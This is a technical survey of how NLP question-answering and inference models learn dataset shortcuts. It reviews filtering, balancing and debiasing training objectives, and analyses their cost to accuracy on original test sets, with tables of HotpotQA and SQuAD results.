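Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Competency Problems* that no single word in language data should reveal anything about the right label. For example, "amazing" usually signals a positive film review, but with negation or sarcasm the review can be negative. By this strict standard, any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because a model can use it without understanding the sentence.

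They show how a small bias in data collection produces such correlations. Suppose there are two labels and "amazing" should appear equally often with each. Whenever a writer thinks of a negative review containing the word, they discard it with probability r and try again. The share of reviews with "amazing" that are positive is then

1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.2, the share is 55.6%. Collecting more reviews in the same way leaves the share at about 55.6% but makes its difference from 50% easier to detect. With 100 occurrences of the word, the share is about 1.1 standard errors from 50%, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 occurrences, it is about 11 standard errors away.

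Filtering can reduce these correlations. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI examples on which a model's confidence had varied during training. It had far fewer words correlated with a label than a random subset of the same size. But they found it unsatisfying to discard whole examples because of one word. In SNLI, "nobody" appears almost only in contradictions, so a filter could remove the word from the data altogether.

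In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing single words is not enough. In their toy example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize the four pairs without learning what "not" means, and then fail on "not very good".

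Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but it can also destroy what the model should learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the XOR function, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same, so the output can be predicted only from both inputs together. Balancing the pairs means showing each one with both outputs, which leaves the model nothing to learn. The same happens in a language dataset when every combination of words is balanced, up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing could remove all shortcuts and keep enough signal.

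This argument applies more strongly to AFLite than to MuSiQue. AFLite's classifier receives the whole example, so a strong enough classifier could remove examples that a model solves by proper reasoning. MuSiQue's tail test withholds the earlier answer, which a model needs to answer a proper two-hop question. Even a perfect reader should fail on "Who succeeded ...?" if the context describes several successions. So a stronger model would not remove well-connected questions unless it could guess the answer or had memorized the pair.

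For MuSiQue, a filter's dependence on a particular model matters most when the filter is meant to remove questions that can be answered from memory. The head test removed questions that Longformer could answer without context, but newer models have memorized many more facts. The current models that Tao and colleagues audited still answered most MuSiQue questions correctly without one supporting paragraph. *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack* (2025) describes a long-context test that filters questions separately for each model. Of 1,582 questions, 594 remained for GPT-4o and 886 for a smaller Qwen model, but only 129 were in the remaining sets of all the models tested.

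Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result as an arms race in which researchers filter a dataset until current models do badly, and larger models solve it within a year or two. Scores on HellaSwag, a filtered commonsense test, rose from 47% to 93%, and scores on WinoGrande rose from 79% to 90%. Higher scores alone do not show whether the new models found subtler shortcuts or became better at the task.

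They also question whether removing all such correlations is desirable. Someone who asks who the US president is without giving a year usually means the current one. A model needs default assumptions like this, even though they are sometimes wrong. The researchers would rather give models more varied contexts, let them refuse or ask when information is missing, and train them on fewer examples. They agree that filtering removes some shortcuts and can help models generalize.

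Other researchers responded by asking which correlations do harm. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that almost every word will correlate with some label, so finding the correlations that threaten a model's reliability requires knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the right label sometimes does depend on the feature, and a model should not learn to ignore it in those cases. For multi-hop questions, the annotated hops provide some of this task knowledge, an advantage over most datasets in this debate.

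In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue that filtering can make the remaining shortcuts harder to study. They propose training on examples that follow a shortcut and testing on examples that break it, so that a model has to overcome the bias by itself. HotpotQA already partly resembles this setup, since most of its training questions are easier than its development questions.

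### Scores on the original test set

RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92.6% to 62.6% when Le Bras and colleagues applied a stricter version of AFLite, but they had filtered the development set as well as the training data. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which shows that the questions had become harder. Le Bras and colleagues give no score on the original development set for the model trained on filtered data, so the filter's effect on performance there is unknown.

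Filtering also leaves less training data, which can lower scores for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on 92,000 random SNLI examples, as many as the strict filter left, its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 88.3%. The loss of data can outweigh the benefit of filtering even on a challenge set. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, an image classifier scored 20.6% after training on all the data, 10.4% with a filtered 40%, and 8.5% with a random 40%.

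Yang and colleagues trained their HotpotQA baseline, without supporting-fact supervision, on progressively harder parts of the training set and tested it on the usual development set.

| Training questions | Number | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90,564 | 42.79 | 56.19 |
| Without the mostly single-hop questions | 72,475 | 41.61 | 55.12 |
| Only the hard questions | 15,661 | 31.07 | 43.61 |

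Removing the mostly single-hop questions lowered F1 by only about one point, although they made up a fifth of the data. Keeping only the hard questions lowered F1 by more than 12 points, but it also removed five-sixths of the data. Without results for random samples of the same sizes, it is unclear whether the model needed the easy questions in particular or just more examples. Either way, training this model only on questions that resemble the test set worked worse than training it on all the questions.

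Reif and Schwartz did include random samples of equal size, but they ran the opposite experiment. They removed the examples that break common patterns from MultiNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, and trained RoBERTa on the remaining 79% of the training data. Its accuracy on the original test averaged 88.4% across three ways of choosing which examples to remove, compared with 90.3% for a random sample. On test examples that break the patterns, one of these ways gave 50.5%, compared with 71.9% for the random sample. Removing the examples that counter a shortcut therefore lowered the original score slightly and the challenge score much more.

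Putting back a fifth of the removed examples recovered about half of the lost accuracy on the challenge set, while further additions helped much less. When the researchers instead left the removed examples out and kept only the third of the shortcut-following data on which the model's confidence varied most, accuracy on the challenge set rose by just 0.9 points.

*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) varied the share of shortcut questions in training from 0% to 90%. With no shortcut questions in training, BiDAF scored 69 F1 on questions without a shortcut, and its score fell as the share of shortcut questions grew. In one example, models trained with more than 70% shortcut questions matched "when" to a date but failed to match "received his master's degree" to "graduate".

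Adding more training questions without a shortcut does not always help. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) reports that when these questions make up a certain share of the training data, models do equally well on questions with and without the shortcut. Beyond that share, scores on questions with the shortcut fall, which would lower the overall score on an original test set that contains many of them. The right share differs between shortcuts, and for shortcuts that models learn less readily, changing the proportions was not enough.

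Researchers can avoid losing data by giving easy questions less weight in training instead of removing them. *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (2020) does this for several shortcuts at once and reports better scores on both the original kind of questions and other datasets. The method also uses knowledge distillation, in which a model learns from another model's predictions. This contributed to the gains, so lower weights alone might not have raised the score on the original questions.

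## Changing the training objective

Filtering discards training data, and adding or removing paragraphs changes what the model reads. Researchers can avoid both by changing the loss instead. An ordinary loss rewards a right answer however the model found it. A modified loss can use an estimate of how well a shortcut alone would do, and reward the model mainly for what the shortcut cannot supply. Lee and colleagues did something similar with their biased predictor, but only on examples with missing evidence.

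### Training alongside a biased model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, start by training a model that can use only the shortcut. Their version for SQuAD scores each sentence by the rare words it shares with the question, so it learns where a keyword match would lead. They then train the main model in combination with this biased one:

P(combined) ∝ P(main) × P(biased)

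The loss depends on the combined prediction, but training updates only the main model, which then answers the test questions alone.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5, so its ordinary loss is 0.69. If the biased model gives the right answer 0.9, the combined probability is also 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.11. If the biased model gives the right answer 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30. The main model therefore learns mostly from questions where the shortcut fails.

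This product relies too heavily on the biased model when the main model can detect that the shortcut is wrong. In a test with artificial cues and three possible labels, the main model learned to cancel out the biased prediction. Where the cue was random, it assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the cue indicated, when it should have assigned 33%. Clark and colleagues therefore let the main model learn how much weight to give the biased prediction on each example, a method they call learned-mixin. But the main model can then set the weight close to zero and learn the shortcut itself, so they also tried a penalty that keeps the biased prediction influential.

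They tested these methods with an updated BiDAF on SQuAD and on Jia and Liang's decoy sentences. The scores are F1.

| Training | Original questions | With decoy sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.61 | 42.54 |
| Less weight on questions the biased model gets right | 80.59 | 41.55 |
| Product | 78.63 | 47.17 |
| Learned-mixin | 80.39 | 42.25 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 75.94 | 51.84 |

The two methods that helped against decoys gained about two points on questions with decoys for every point they lost on the original questions. The best result is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty on the test set. They also designed the biased model around a known feature of the decoys, which never repeat a pronoun or number from the question. With a more general biased model, the same method scored 48.30 with decoys and 74.14 without.

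Adding varied decoys to the training data, as Wang and Bansal did, worked far better on this test and lowered the score on the original questions by only about a point, though they used a different version of BiDAF. With a biased model, however, researchers need to know only the shortcut, not how to write text that defeats it.

Clark and colleagues expected some loss on the original questions, partly because the main model learns little from questions the biased model already answers, which in effect shrinks the training set. But the loss is not inevitable. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, they left questions about locations out of the training data and then tested on location questions. The product raised EM on these from 41.23 to 44.42, and on ordinary questions from 59.27 to 60.02.

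### Lowering confidence instead

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, wanted a model to keep learning from the easy examples without becoming too sure of them. Their method, confidence regularization, first trains a "teacher" model in the ordinary way. A biased model then supplies a number β for each example, the probability it gives to the right label. The researchers use β to flatten the teacher's prediction:

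new P(label) ∝ P(teacher's label)^(1 − β)

Finally, they train a fresh copy of the model to reproduce the teacher's flattened predictions. If the teacher gives three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and β is 0.8, the new targets are about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. If β is 0.1, the first label's target is 0.87. The new model still learns which label is most likely, but training rewards it less for using a cue that the biased model can use.

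With BERT on MultiNLI, confidence regularization kept accuracy on the original test at 84.3% and raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%. The product method reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the original test. On FEVER, where a model checks a claim against evidence, confidence regularization raised accuracy on the original test from 85.8% to 86.4% and two challenge scores by about two points each.

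It did less well on Quora Question Pairs, where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy on true duplicates fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. On misleading pairs, which share most of their words but differ in meaning, accuracy rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%. The product method reached 49.9% on those pairs, but its accuracy on duplicates fell further, to 80.8%.

Utama and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the shortcut is. Their biased model gave the right label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the Quora training examples, compared with 12% in MultiNLI, so many of the flattened Quora targets contained little information. HotpotQA may be closer to Quora, given how well Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model did. If so, confidence regularization would probably lower scores on its standard test set too.

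They also recombined the biased model with a model trained using the product method. The combined model's MultiNLI accuracy returned to the ordinary level, but its HANS score was poor again. Most of the accuracy lost on the original test had therefore come from the shortcut.

*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) later applied learned-mixin and confidence regularization to BERT on SQuAD, targeting one shortcut at a time. It measured reliance on a shortcut by comparing scores on questions where the shortcut helps with scores on questions where it does not. Learned-mixin reduced reliance the most on average but often lowered the score on SQuAD, and neither method reduced reliance every time. In one case, confidence regularization targeted the shortcut of choosing answers close to the question's words. The model gained 7.5 F1 on another dataset but relied more on that shortcut,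 so a better score on unfamiliar questions does not by itself show that shortcut use has fallen.

### Two shortcut routes and one reasoning route

Guo and colleagues adapted this approach to multi-hop questions. In one of their examples, the question is when the 2008 presidential candidate whose Director of Research was Devorah Adler left the US Senate. One paragraph identifies the candidate as Barack Obama, and another gives his years in the Senate as 2005 to 2008.

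They divide the context into one paragraph, S, and the remaining paragraphs, R, with each paragraph taking a turn as S. Their causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, has three routes from the question to the model's output:

- **Through S alone.** The model matches "until when" to "from 2005 to 2008" in Obama's paragraph and never uses the paragraph about Adler.
- **Through R alone.** No paragraph in R mentions a period of time, so the model concludes by elimination that S must be a supporting paragraph.
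- **Through S and R together.** The model uses Adler's paragraph to identify Obama, then finds his dates.

The first two are the shortcuts, and the aim is to keep only the third. The idea comes from *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on questions about images. A model asked for the color of some bananas may answer "yellow" even if the picture shows green ones. Niu and colleagues estimate what the model would answer from the question alone and subtract that from its full prediction.

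### What the model computes

During training, Guo and colleagues get three sets of scores from the same model, which I write here as F(S, R), F(S, R\*) and F(S\*, R):

1. F(S, R) uses the complete context.
2. F(S, R\*) keeps S but replaces the other paragraphs with random ones from other questions. The model can no longer find Adler's employer, so only a shortcut leads from S to the answer.
3. F(S\*, R) keeps the other paragraphs but corrupts S. A program selects 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in S. It replaces 80% of these with random tokens and 10% with a blank marker, and leaves the rest unchanged.

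A fourth term, K, stands for what the model would predict if it had read S and R but could not combine them. No altered context can create that situation, so K is a constant that the model learns. The scores used in training and at test time are

training score = F(S, R\*) + F(S\*, R) + F(S, R) − K

test score = F(S, R) − K

The method applies these formulas to the start and end of the answer, the answer type, and the supporting paragraphs and sentences. It needs extra computation in training but not at test time.

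Adding scores before turning them into probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the training formula is a version of Clark and colleagues' product with two shortcut terms. If those terms already favor the right answer, training does less to make F(S, R) favor it too. But Clark and colleagues train their biased model separately so that it learns the shortcut. Here one model produces all three terms, and no separate loss makes the first two capture shortcuts.

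The corrupted version of S is also a doubtful substitute for a missing paragraph. The program changes only about 13.5% of the tokens, so Obama's paragraph will often still contain his name and the dates. Because Adler's paragraph is intact in R, the model can often still make both hops. The second shortcut term may therefore include some of the reasoning that the method is meant to encourage.

### What the constant can remove

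Subtracting K does less than the comparison with images suggests, because K is the same for every question. In the version that Guo and colleagues prefer, K has a separate value for each position in the text. It can correct a general preference, such as one for early positions, but not the association between "until when" and one particular date. Niu and colleagues subtract a prediction that depends on the question, so they can correct a model's tendency to answer "yellow" to "What color are the bananas?" *Causal Walk* describes a fact-checking method that similarly subtracts the output of a model that sees only the claim.

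They also tried a uniform K, with the same value for all positions. Subtracting the same number from every candidate's score doesn't change the candidates' order or probabilities, so this K has no effect for answer positions. Any reduction in shortcut use must come mainly from the sum used in training.

Niu and colleagues use their constant in a formula that also includes the question, so a uniform value does not cancel out. The uniform value was their best choice. On a test where typical answers differ from those in training, it raised one model's accuracy from 38.46% to 55.05%, while an unconstrained constant lowered it to 27.52%. On a dataset without this difference, that model's accuracy fell from 63.10% to 60.94%, while another model's hardly changed.

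### Results on HotpotQA

Guo and colleagues applied their method to BERT, XLNet and two graph-based models, DFGN and HGN. They calculated DiRe scores as average F1 on Trivedi and colleagues' probe and left out the step that takes the lower of two scores for each question. The table shows answer F1.

| Model | Original set, ordinary | Original set, counterfactual | DiRe score, ordinary | DiRe score, counterfactual |
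|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 | 74.0 | 47.5 | 45.5 |
| XLNet | 76.2 | 75.9 | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| DFGN | 71.7 | 73.3 | 44.5 | 48.3 |
| HGN | 73.3 | 70.9 | 47.0 | 41.1 |

The paper concludes that the method reduces disconnected reasoning "while maintaining the same accuracy on the original dataset". This is true of BERT, which had a modest reduction and almost no loss of accuracy. XLNet also kept its accuracy, but its DiRe score barely changed. HGN had by far the largest reduction, 5.9 points, but also the largest loss on the original set, 2.4 points. DFGN gained 1.6 points on the original set, but its DiRe score rose by 3.8.

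The EM of 44.5 given for DFGN's DiRe score before the change is probably a copying error. The F1 is also 44.5, and in every other case the EM is about 12 points below the F1, so the true EM was probably closer to 32. This would explain why the EM results seem to contradict the rise for DFGN, with a drop from 44.5 to 35.9.

The paper gives one result per model, so some of these differences may be due to chance, especially since an ordinary DFGN scored differently in Ding and colleagues' two papers. Even so, the four results do not support a general claim that the method reduces shortcut use without lowering scores on standard test sets.

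The reductions were larger for supporting facts than for answers. BERT's DiRe score for supporting sentences fell from 64.1 to 54.6 F1, while its original score fell only from 83.8 to 82.8. For whole paragraphs, its DiRe score fell from 17.3 to 3.7 EM, but only from 73.9 to 67.5 F1.

BERT may have improved its DiRe score on paragraph selection by learning to pick two paragraphs every time, without getting better at connecting facts. Each half of the probe contains only one supporting paragraph, so a model that always picks two would add a distractor each time. If the distractors differed, the combined selection would contain two right paragraphs and two wrong ones, which gives an EM of 0 and an F1 of 67. BERT's scores after the change are very close to these.

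### A trade-off within one method

Guo and colleagues also trained BERT with only one of the two shortcut terms, and with the uniform constant. All scores are F1.

| Training | Answers, original | Answers, DiRe | Sentences, original | Sentences, DiRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.2 | 47.5 | 83.8 | 64.1 |
| Random other paragraphs only | 74.2 | 50.2 | 85.7 | 61.9 |
| Corrupted paragraph only | 74.6 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 57.7 |
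| Both terms | 74.0 | 45.5 | 82.8 | 54.6 |
| Both terms, uniform constant | 73.8 | 45.9 | 76.6 | 46.3 |

The DiRe score for answers rose when training used only one term. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model switches to the other shortcut when training discourages only one. This is plausible, although the changes are small.

The sentence scores show more clearly when the original score starts to fall. Using only the corrupted paragraph lowered the DiRe score by 6.4 points and raised the original score by 1.8. Adding the second term lowered the DiRe score by another 3.1 points but also lowered the original score by 2.8. Switching to the uniform constant lowered the DiRe score from 54.6 to 46.3 and the original score from 82.8 to 76.6.

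The first change improves both measures. With the later changes, the two scores fall by similar amounts, which could just mean the model has become worse at finding supporting sentences. Guo and colleagues prefer the constant that varies by position, which keeps most of the reduction in the DiRe score and avoids most of the drop in the standard test score. Their choice also shows that a lower DiRe score is not always better.

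### The claim on a second dataset

In the published version of the paper, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with three of the models, training and testing them on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table again shows answer F1.

| Model | Original set, ordinary | Original set, counterfactual | DiRe score, ordinary | DiRe score, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.7 | 58.9 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| DFGN | 55.6 | 49.6 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
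| HGN | 60.3 | 57.7 | 11.6 | 9.7 |

All three models lost points on the original set, though the paper describes the scores as comparable. DFGN lost 6.0 points there, while its DiRe score fell by only 1.3. The paper treats the difference between the two scores as a measure of true multi-hop reasoning. By that measure, DFGN fell from 46.3 to 41.6 and HGN from 48.7 to 48.0. Only BERT improved, from 48.1 to 49.1, but its score for supporting sentences on the original set dropped from 83.1 to 74.4.

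Separate shortcut models might avoid some of these problems. *Counterfactual Variable Control for Robust and Interpretable Question Answering* describes a network with a main branch and several shortcut branches, each of which has its own loss and receives only part of the input. With BERT on SQuAD, the method raised scores on three adversarial sets by about six points each, while the score on the original set fell from 88.4 to 87.2. That drop was smaller than the worst ones Guo and colleagues reported, but SQuAD rarely requires more than one hop.

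### Objectives for written reasoning

Large language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so a training objective can reward the steps as well as the result. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) do this by training on pairs of examples, each with an original and an altered version. To make the altered version, they either replace a supporting fact so that the reasoning and the answer have to change, or change what the question asks for. The model learns to produce the right response to each version. An extra loss term trains it to prefer the original response for the original input and the altered response for the altered one.

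A model that does not use the connecting fact cannot meet this requirement when that fact changes. For the question about Adler, an altered context might name a different candidate with different dates in the Senate. A model that always chose Obama's dates would answer only one version correctly. Unlike methods that discount a shortcut's contribution, this objective does not reduce what the model can learn from easy questions.

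Averaged over three language models and HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, the trained models answered 92.8% of questions correctly. In 89.0% of responses, every step had support and the reasoning led to the submitted answer. Both figures were the highest among the fine-tuning methods that Chu and colleagues compared, so better reasoning did not lower accuracy in this comparison. The results do not show how the models would score on the DiRe probe, because the models always had sufficient evidence and written steps may not show how a model reached its answer.

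## How large the cost on the original test set is, and why it arises

Guo and colleagues say they proposed their counterfactual method because earlier fixes significantly lower performance on the original data. They repeat the claim later in the paper without the word "significantly".

The papers cited for this claim don't support it. Jiang and Bansal found small changes in both directions, Lee and colleagues found gains, and Trivedi and colleagues did not measure the effect.

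### The measured changes

The table shows how each fix changed a model's scores, in points. The decoy rows use EM and the others use F1. A fix works as intended if the challenge score rises or the DiRe score falls. For pseudo-evidentiality training, the RoBERTa row compares the full method with a version trained without either kind of evidence example. The last three rows are for 2WikiMultiHopQA and the rest are for HotpotQA.

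| Method | Model | Original set | Challenge set | DiRe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddDoc | One-hop | −0.8 | +11.0 | |
| AddDoc | One-hop with supporting facts | +2.0 | +10.7 | |
| AddDoc | Two-hop | −2.0 | +6.0 | |
| AddDoc | Two-hop with supporting facts | +0.7 | +14.6 | |
| AddDoc | Modular network | −0.8 | +4.6 | |
| Decoy sentences, 2021 | Baseline | +0.5 | +12.0 | |
| Decoy sentences, 2021 | DFGN | −1.9 | +14.2 | |
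| Decoy sentences, 2023 | Baseline | +0.7 | +12.0 | |
| Decoy sentences, 2023 | DFGN | +0.7 | +16.5 | |
| Decoy sentences, 2023 | SAE | −2.2 | +10.0 | |
| Pseudo-evidentiality | RoBERTa | +3.8 | +3.8 | |
| Pseudo-evidentiality | Graph-based system | +0.7 | +1.6 | |
| Counterfactual | BERT | −0.2 | | −2.0 |
| Counterfactual | XLNet | −0.3 | | −0.5 |
| Counterfactual | DFGN | +1.6 | | +3.8 |
| Counterfactual | HGN | −2.4 | | −5.9 |
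| Counterfactual, 2WikiMultiHopQA | BERT | −0.8 | | −1.8 |
| Counterfactual, 2WikiMultiHopQA | DFGN | −6.0 | | −1.3 |
| Counterfactual, 2WikiMultiHopQA | HGN | −2.6 | | −1.9 |

On HotpotQA, eight scores on the original test set fell and eight rose, and no fall exceeded 2.4 points. The three largest falls in the table all come from the counterfactual method, which Guo and colleagues proposed to avoid such losses.

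Many of these changes are too small to interpret individually. HotpotQA's development set has 7,405 questions, so an EM of around 45 has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the choice of questions alone. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. Jiang and Bansal report that their gains on the decoy test are statistically significant, but they report no significance test for the changes that decoy training caused on the original set.

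### Three things that look like a cost

The cost on the original test set is the difference between two models' scores on that set. The 18-point drop that Trivedi and colleagues found for XLNet is not such a cost, because it is a difference between scores on two tests, one of them harder. Guo and colleagues may have meant drops like this one.

Filtering also leaves fewer questions for training. Training on a random sample of the same size shows how much of the drop in score comes from this alone. Suppose a model scores 80 after training on all the questions, 77 after training on a random half and 76 after training on a filtered half. Three of the four lost points then come from having less data, and one comes from losing the easy questions in particular.

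### When a shortcut beats reasoning

The comparison behind MuSiQue's filter also explains why a fix can lower the score on the original test set. A model that works through all k hops answers correctly with probability pᵏ, where p is its chance of getting each hop right, and one that skips to the last hop does so with probability r. If r is higher than pᵏ, a model that stops using the shortcut will lose points.

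Here is an invented case with two-hop questions, where p is 0.8 and r is 0.75. A model that always reasons gets 0.8² = 64% of the questions right. Suppose that 60% of the questions have a shortcut, and another model uses it wherever it can and reasons on the rest. That model scores

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 70.6%

Teaching the shortcut user to reason every time would therefore lower its score on the original test by 6.6 points. Suppose that decoys halve r but don't affect a model that always reasons. The shortcut user's score then falls to 48.1%, while the other model's stays at 64%. The table also shows the results for p = 0.9.

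| Model | Original test | Test with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8, uses shortcuts | 70.6% | 48.1% |
| p = 0.8, always reasons | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| p = 0.9, uses shortcuts | 77.4% | 54.9% |
| p = 0.9, always reasons | 81.0% | 81.0% |

With the more reliable hops, reasoning wins on both tests and the cost disappears. If s is the share of questions with a shortcut, the general formula is

cost = s × (r − pᵏ)

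With r at 0.75, the loss from always reasoning reaches zero when p is about 0.87 for two hops, 0.91 for three and 0.93 for four. If p stays at 0.8, the loss grows from 6.6 points for two hops to 14.3 for three and 20.4 for four. A fix could therefore lower scores most on long chains, but nearly all the measurements in the table come from two-hop questions.

A fix can also raise the original score if it makes the model better at each hop. In the invented case, if training with decoys raised p from 0.8 to 0.85, a model that always reasoned would score 72.3%, compared with 70.6% before. Supporting-fact supervision may help this way because it trains the model to find the evidence for both hops.

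### How well this explanation fits

The formula assumes that hops fail independently and are equally difficult. MuSiQue's results fit these assumptions fairly well. If we treat F1 as the share of correct answers, the model that answers one hop at a time got each hop right 76% of the time on two-hop questions, 78% on three-hop questions and 73% on four-hop questions.

A model that gets each hop right 76% of the time would complete a two-hop chain 58% of the time, if errors on the two hops are independent. Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model scored 67 F1 on HotpotQA, which suggests that models of that period could score higher by using shortcuts than by reasoning through both hops. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from datasets that differ in difficulty.

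Jiang and Bansal's two-hop model provides some more direct evidence. With normal training, adding supporting-fact supervision lowered its score on the original data from 47.68 to 46.41 EM. They suggest that the model without this supervision had overfitted to predicting the final answer. After training with decoys, the supervised model led by 47.08 to 45.71, as one would expect if the other model's earlier lead had come from shortcuts. In Utama and colleagues' experiment with MultiNLI, adding a shortcut model back in restored most of the lost accuracy, which also supports this explanation.

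The largest HotpotQA drop in the table of measured changes is 2.4 points, well below 6.6, possibly because the fixes are incomplete. If the model in the invented case learned to reason on only a quarter of the questions with shortcuts, it would lose 1.7 points on the original test and gain 4.0 with decoys. After retraining, Jiang and Bansal's models without supporting-fact supervision still scored about four to five points lower with decoys than without them, so they had probably kept some of their shortcuts. A small drop on the original test set can therefore mean either that a model reasons well or that it has hardly changed.

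The best test would score questions with and without shortcuts separately, since the loss should appear only on those with shortcuts. Jiang and Bansal do not split their original-set scores this way. Lee and colleagues' results allow a similar split, but they show gains both on the questions that a single-paragraph model failed and on the rest.

### Inoculation and the training mix

Decoy examples might also lower the original score by teaching a model habits that suit only the decoys. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, studied this by taking a model with normal training and training it further on a small number of challenge examples. They describe three possible outcomes:

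- The model does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model could learn what was missing.
- Neither score changes. The model probably cannot handle whatever makes the challenge set hard.
- The original score falls, whether or not the challenge score rises. The challenge examples probably conflict with the original data in some way.

They tried this on several challenge sets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One set added the phrase "and true is true" to sentences. For one model, 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap between its original and challenge scores, and its original score stayed high. On a set with misspelled words, its challenge score hardly improved and its original score stayed the same.

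On a set that tests reasoning about numbers, training on 100 examples closed the whole gap but substantially lowered the original score. The model probably didn't learn arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could answer more than 80% of the set. For example, 35% of its sentence pairs had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". The model could raise its challenge score by learning a new shortcut that did not work on the original data.

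Training BiDAF on 400 of Jia and Liang's decoy examples for SQuAD also closed more than 60% of the gap but lowered its score on the original data by 7%. Liu and colleagues think the model learned to use the decoy's fixed position at the end of the paragraph. The score fell even though they stopped training after five epochs without improvement on the original development set, partly to keep the model from forgetting the original task.

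*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for questions about tables. Further training on altered examples raised scores on the difficult altered questions but lowered them on the original test sets.

The choice of decoy examples may affect how much performance drops on the original test set. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, trained a small model on Jia and Liang's decoy examples for five epochs and recorded how much its F1 on each example varied. They then trained the normally trained model for one epoch on the 100 to 700 examples whose F1 had varied most. They report better results than with random examples, and little drop in performance on other data. But they seem to have measured the improvement on all 1,787 decoy examples, including the ones used for training, so some of it may be memorization.

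Keeping the original examples in the training data seems to matter more. BiDAF lost only 0.7 points when Jia and Liang retrained it on the original data plus decoys. Ding and colleagues' DFGN lost 6.5 points when they trained it on decoy examples alone, but 1.9 when they added a quarter of those examples to the original data. The single-paragraph model lost eight points when Min and colleagues replaced the original distractors in training. These comparisons suggest that most of the larger losses come from training on a mix unlike the original data, and that researchers can avoid much of the loss.

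It explains less about AddDoc, where regular examples made up about 70% of the mix. The calculation below uses Liu and colleagues' definition of the gap, which is the difference between the original and challenge scores before the model has seen any decoys.

| Model | Gap before decoy training | Share closed | Original-set change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 15.7 | 70% | −0.8 |
| One-hop with supporting facts | 9.1 | 117% | +2.0 |
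| Two-hop | 13.0 | 46% | −2.0 |
| Two-hop with supporting facts | 14.1 | 103% | +0.7 |

The models with supporting-fact supervision closed the whole gap without losing points on the original test set, while the others closed only part of it and lost points. All four models trained on the same decoys in the same proportion, so the decoys cannot be incompatible with the original data in general. Whether a model loses points depends on what else it learned, which fits the explanation based on how reliably it completes each hop.

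### Confidence, noise and capacity

Another possible cause is that a model becomes less sure of well-supported answers, a problem that Utama and colleagues' confidence regularization addresses. Lee and colleagues expected their uniform penalty to lower confidence in this way, but their measurements did not clearly show this. The model with the penalty also scored 3.2 points higher on the original set than the version with neither kind of evidence example.

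Lower confidence does not reduce EM or F1 if the model's top answer stays the same, because the standard test scores only that answer. Confidence matters much more when a model can refuse to answer. Unnecessary refusals could account for the entire 7.6-point drop that Sato and colleagues measured.

Errors in automatically generated text could also teach a model something false. Jiang and Bansal's manual check suggests that few of AddDoc's decoys, if any, make the fake answer valid. The models with supporting-fact supervision also trained on this text and improved on the original set, so such errors are unlikely to be the main cause, though they may have reduced those models' gains.

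A model may also lack the capacity to learn both the ordinary questions and the harder ones. If so, stronger models should lose less, but the two-hop model lost more than the one-hop model, and SAE lost points although it was the strongest model in its comparison. A stronger model may also be better at shortcuts and so have more points to lose. Large neural networks can memorize random labels, so they are probably not too small to represent the right behavior, though they may still fail to learn it from the available examples.

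### When accuracy and robustness have to conflict

Researchers working on images have proved that robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a model has to tell two classes apart. One feature of the input indicates the right class 95% of the time. Many other features each give only a faint hint, but their average indicates the right class more than 99% of the time.

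An adversary can shift every feature by a small amount. This is enough to make the faint features point to the wrong class, but not enough to reverse the strong one. A model that uses the average now fails almost every time, while one that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% on both kinds of input. More generally, if the strong feature is right with probability q and a model makes errors on a share δ of ordinary inputs, then

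accuracy under attack ≤ δ × q / (1 − q)

When q is 0.95, a model that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data cannot raise this limit, because no feature that is safe from the adversary is right more than 95% of the time.

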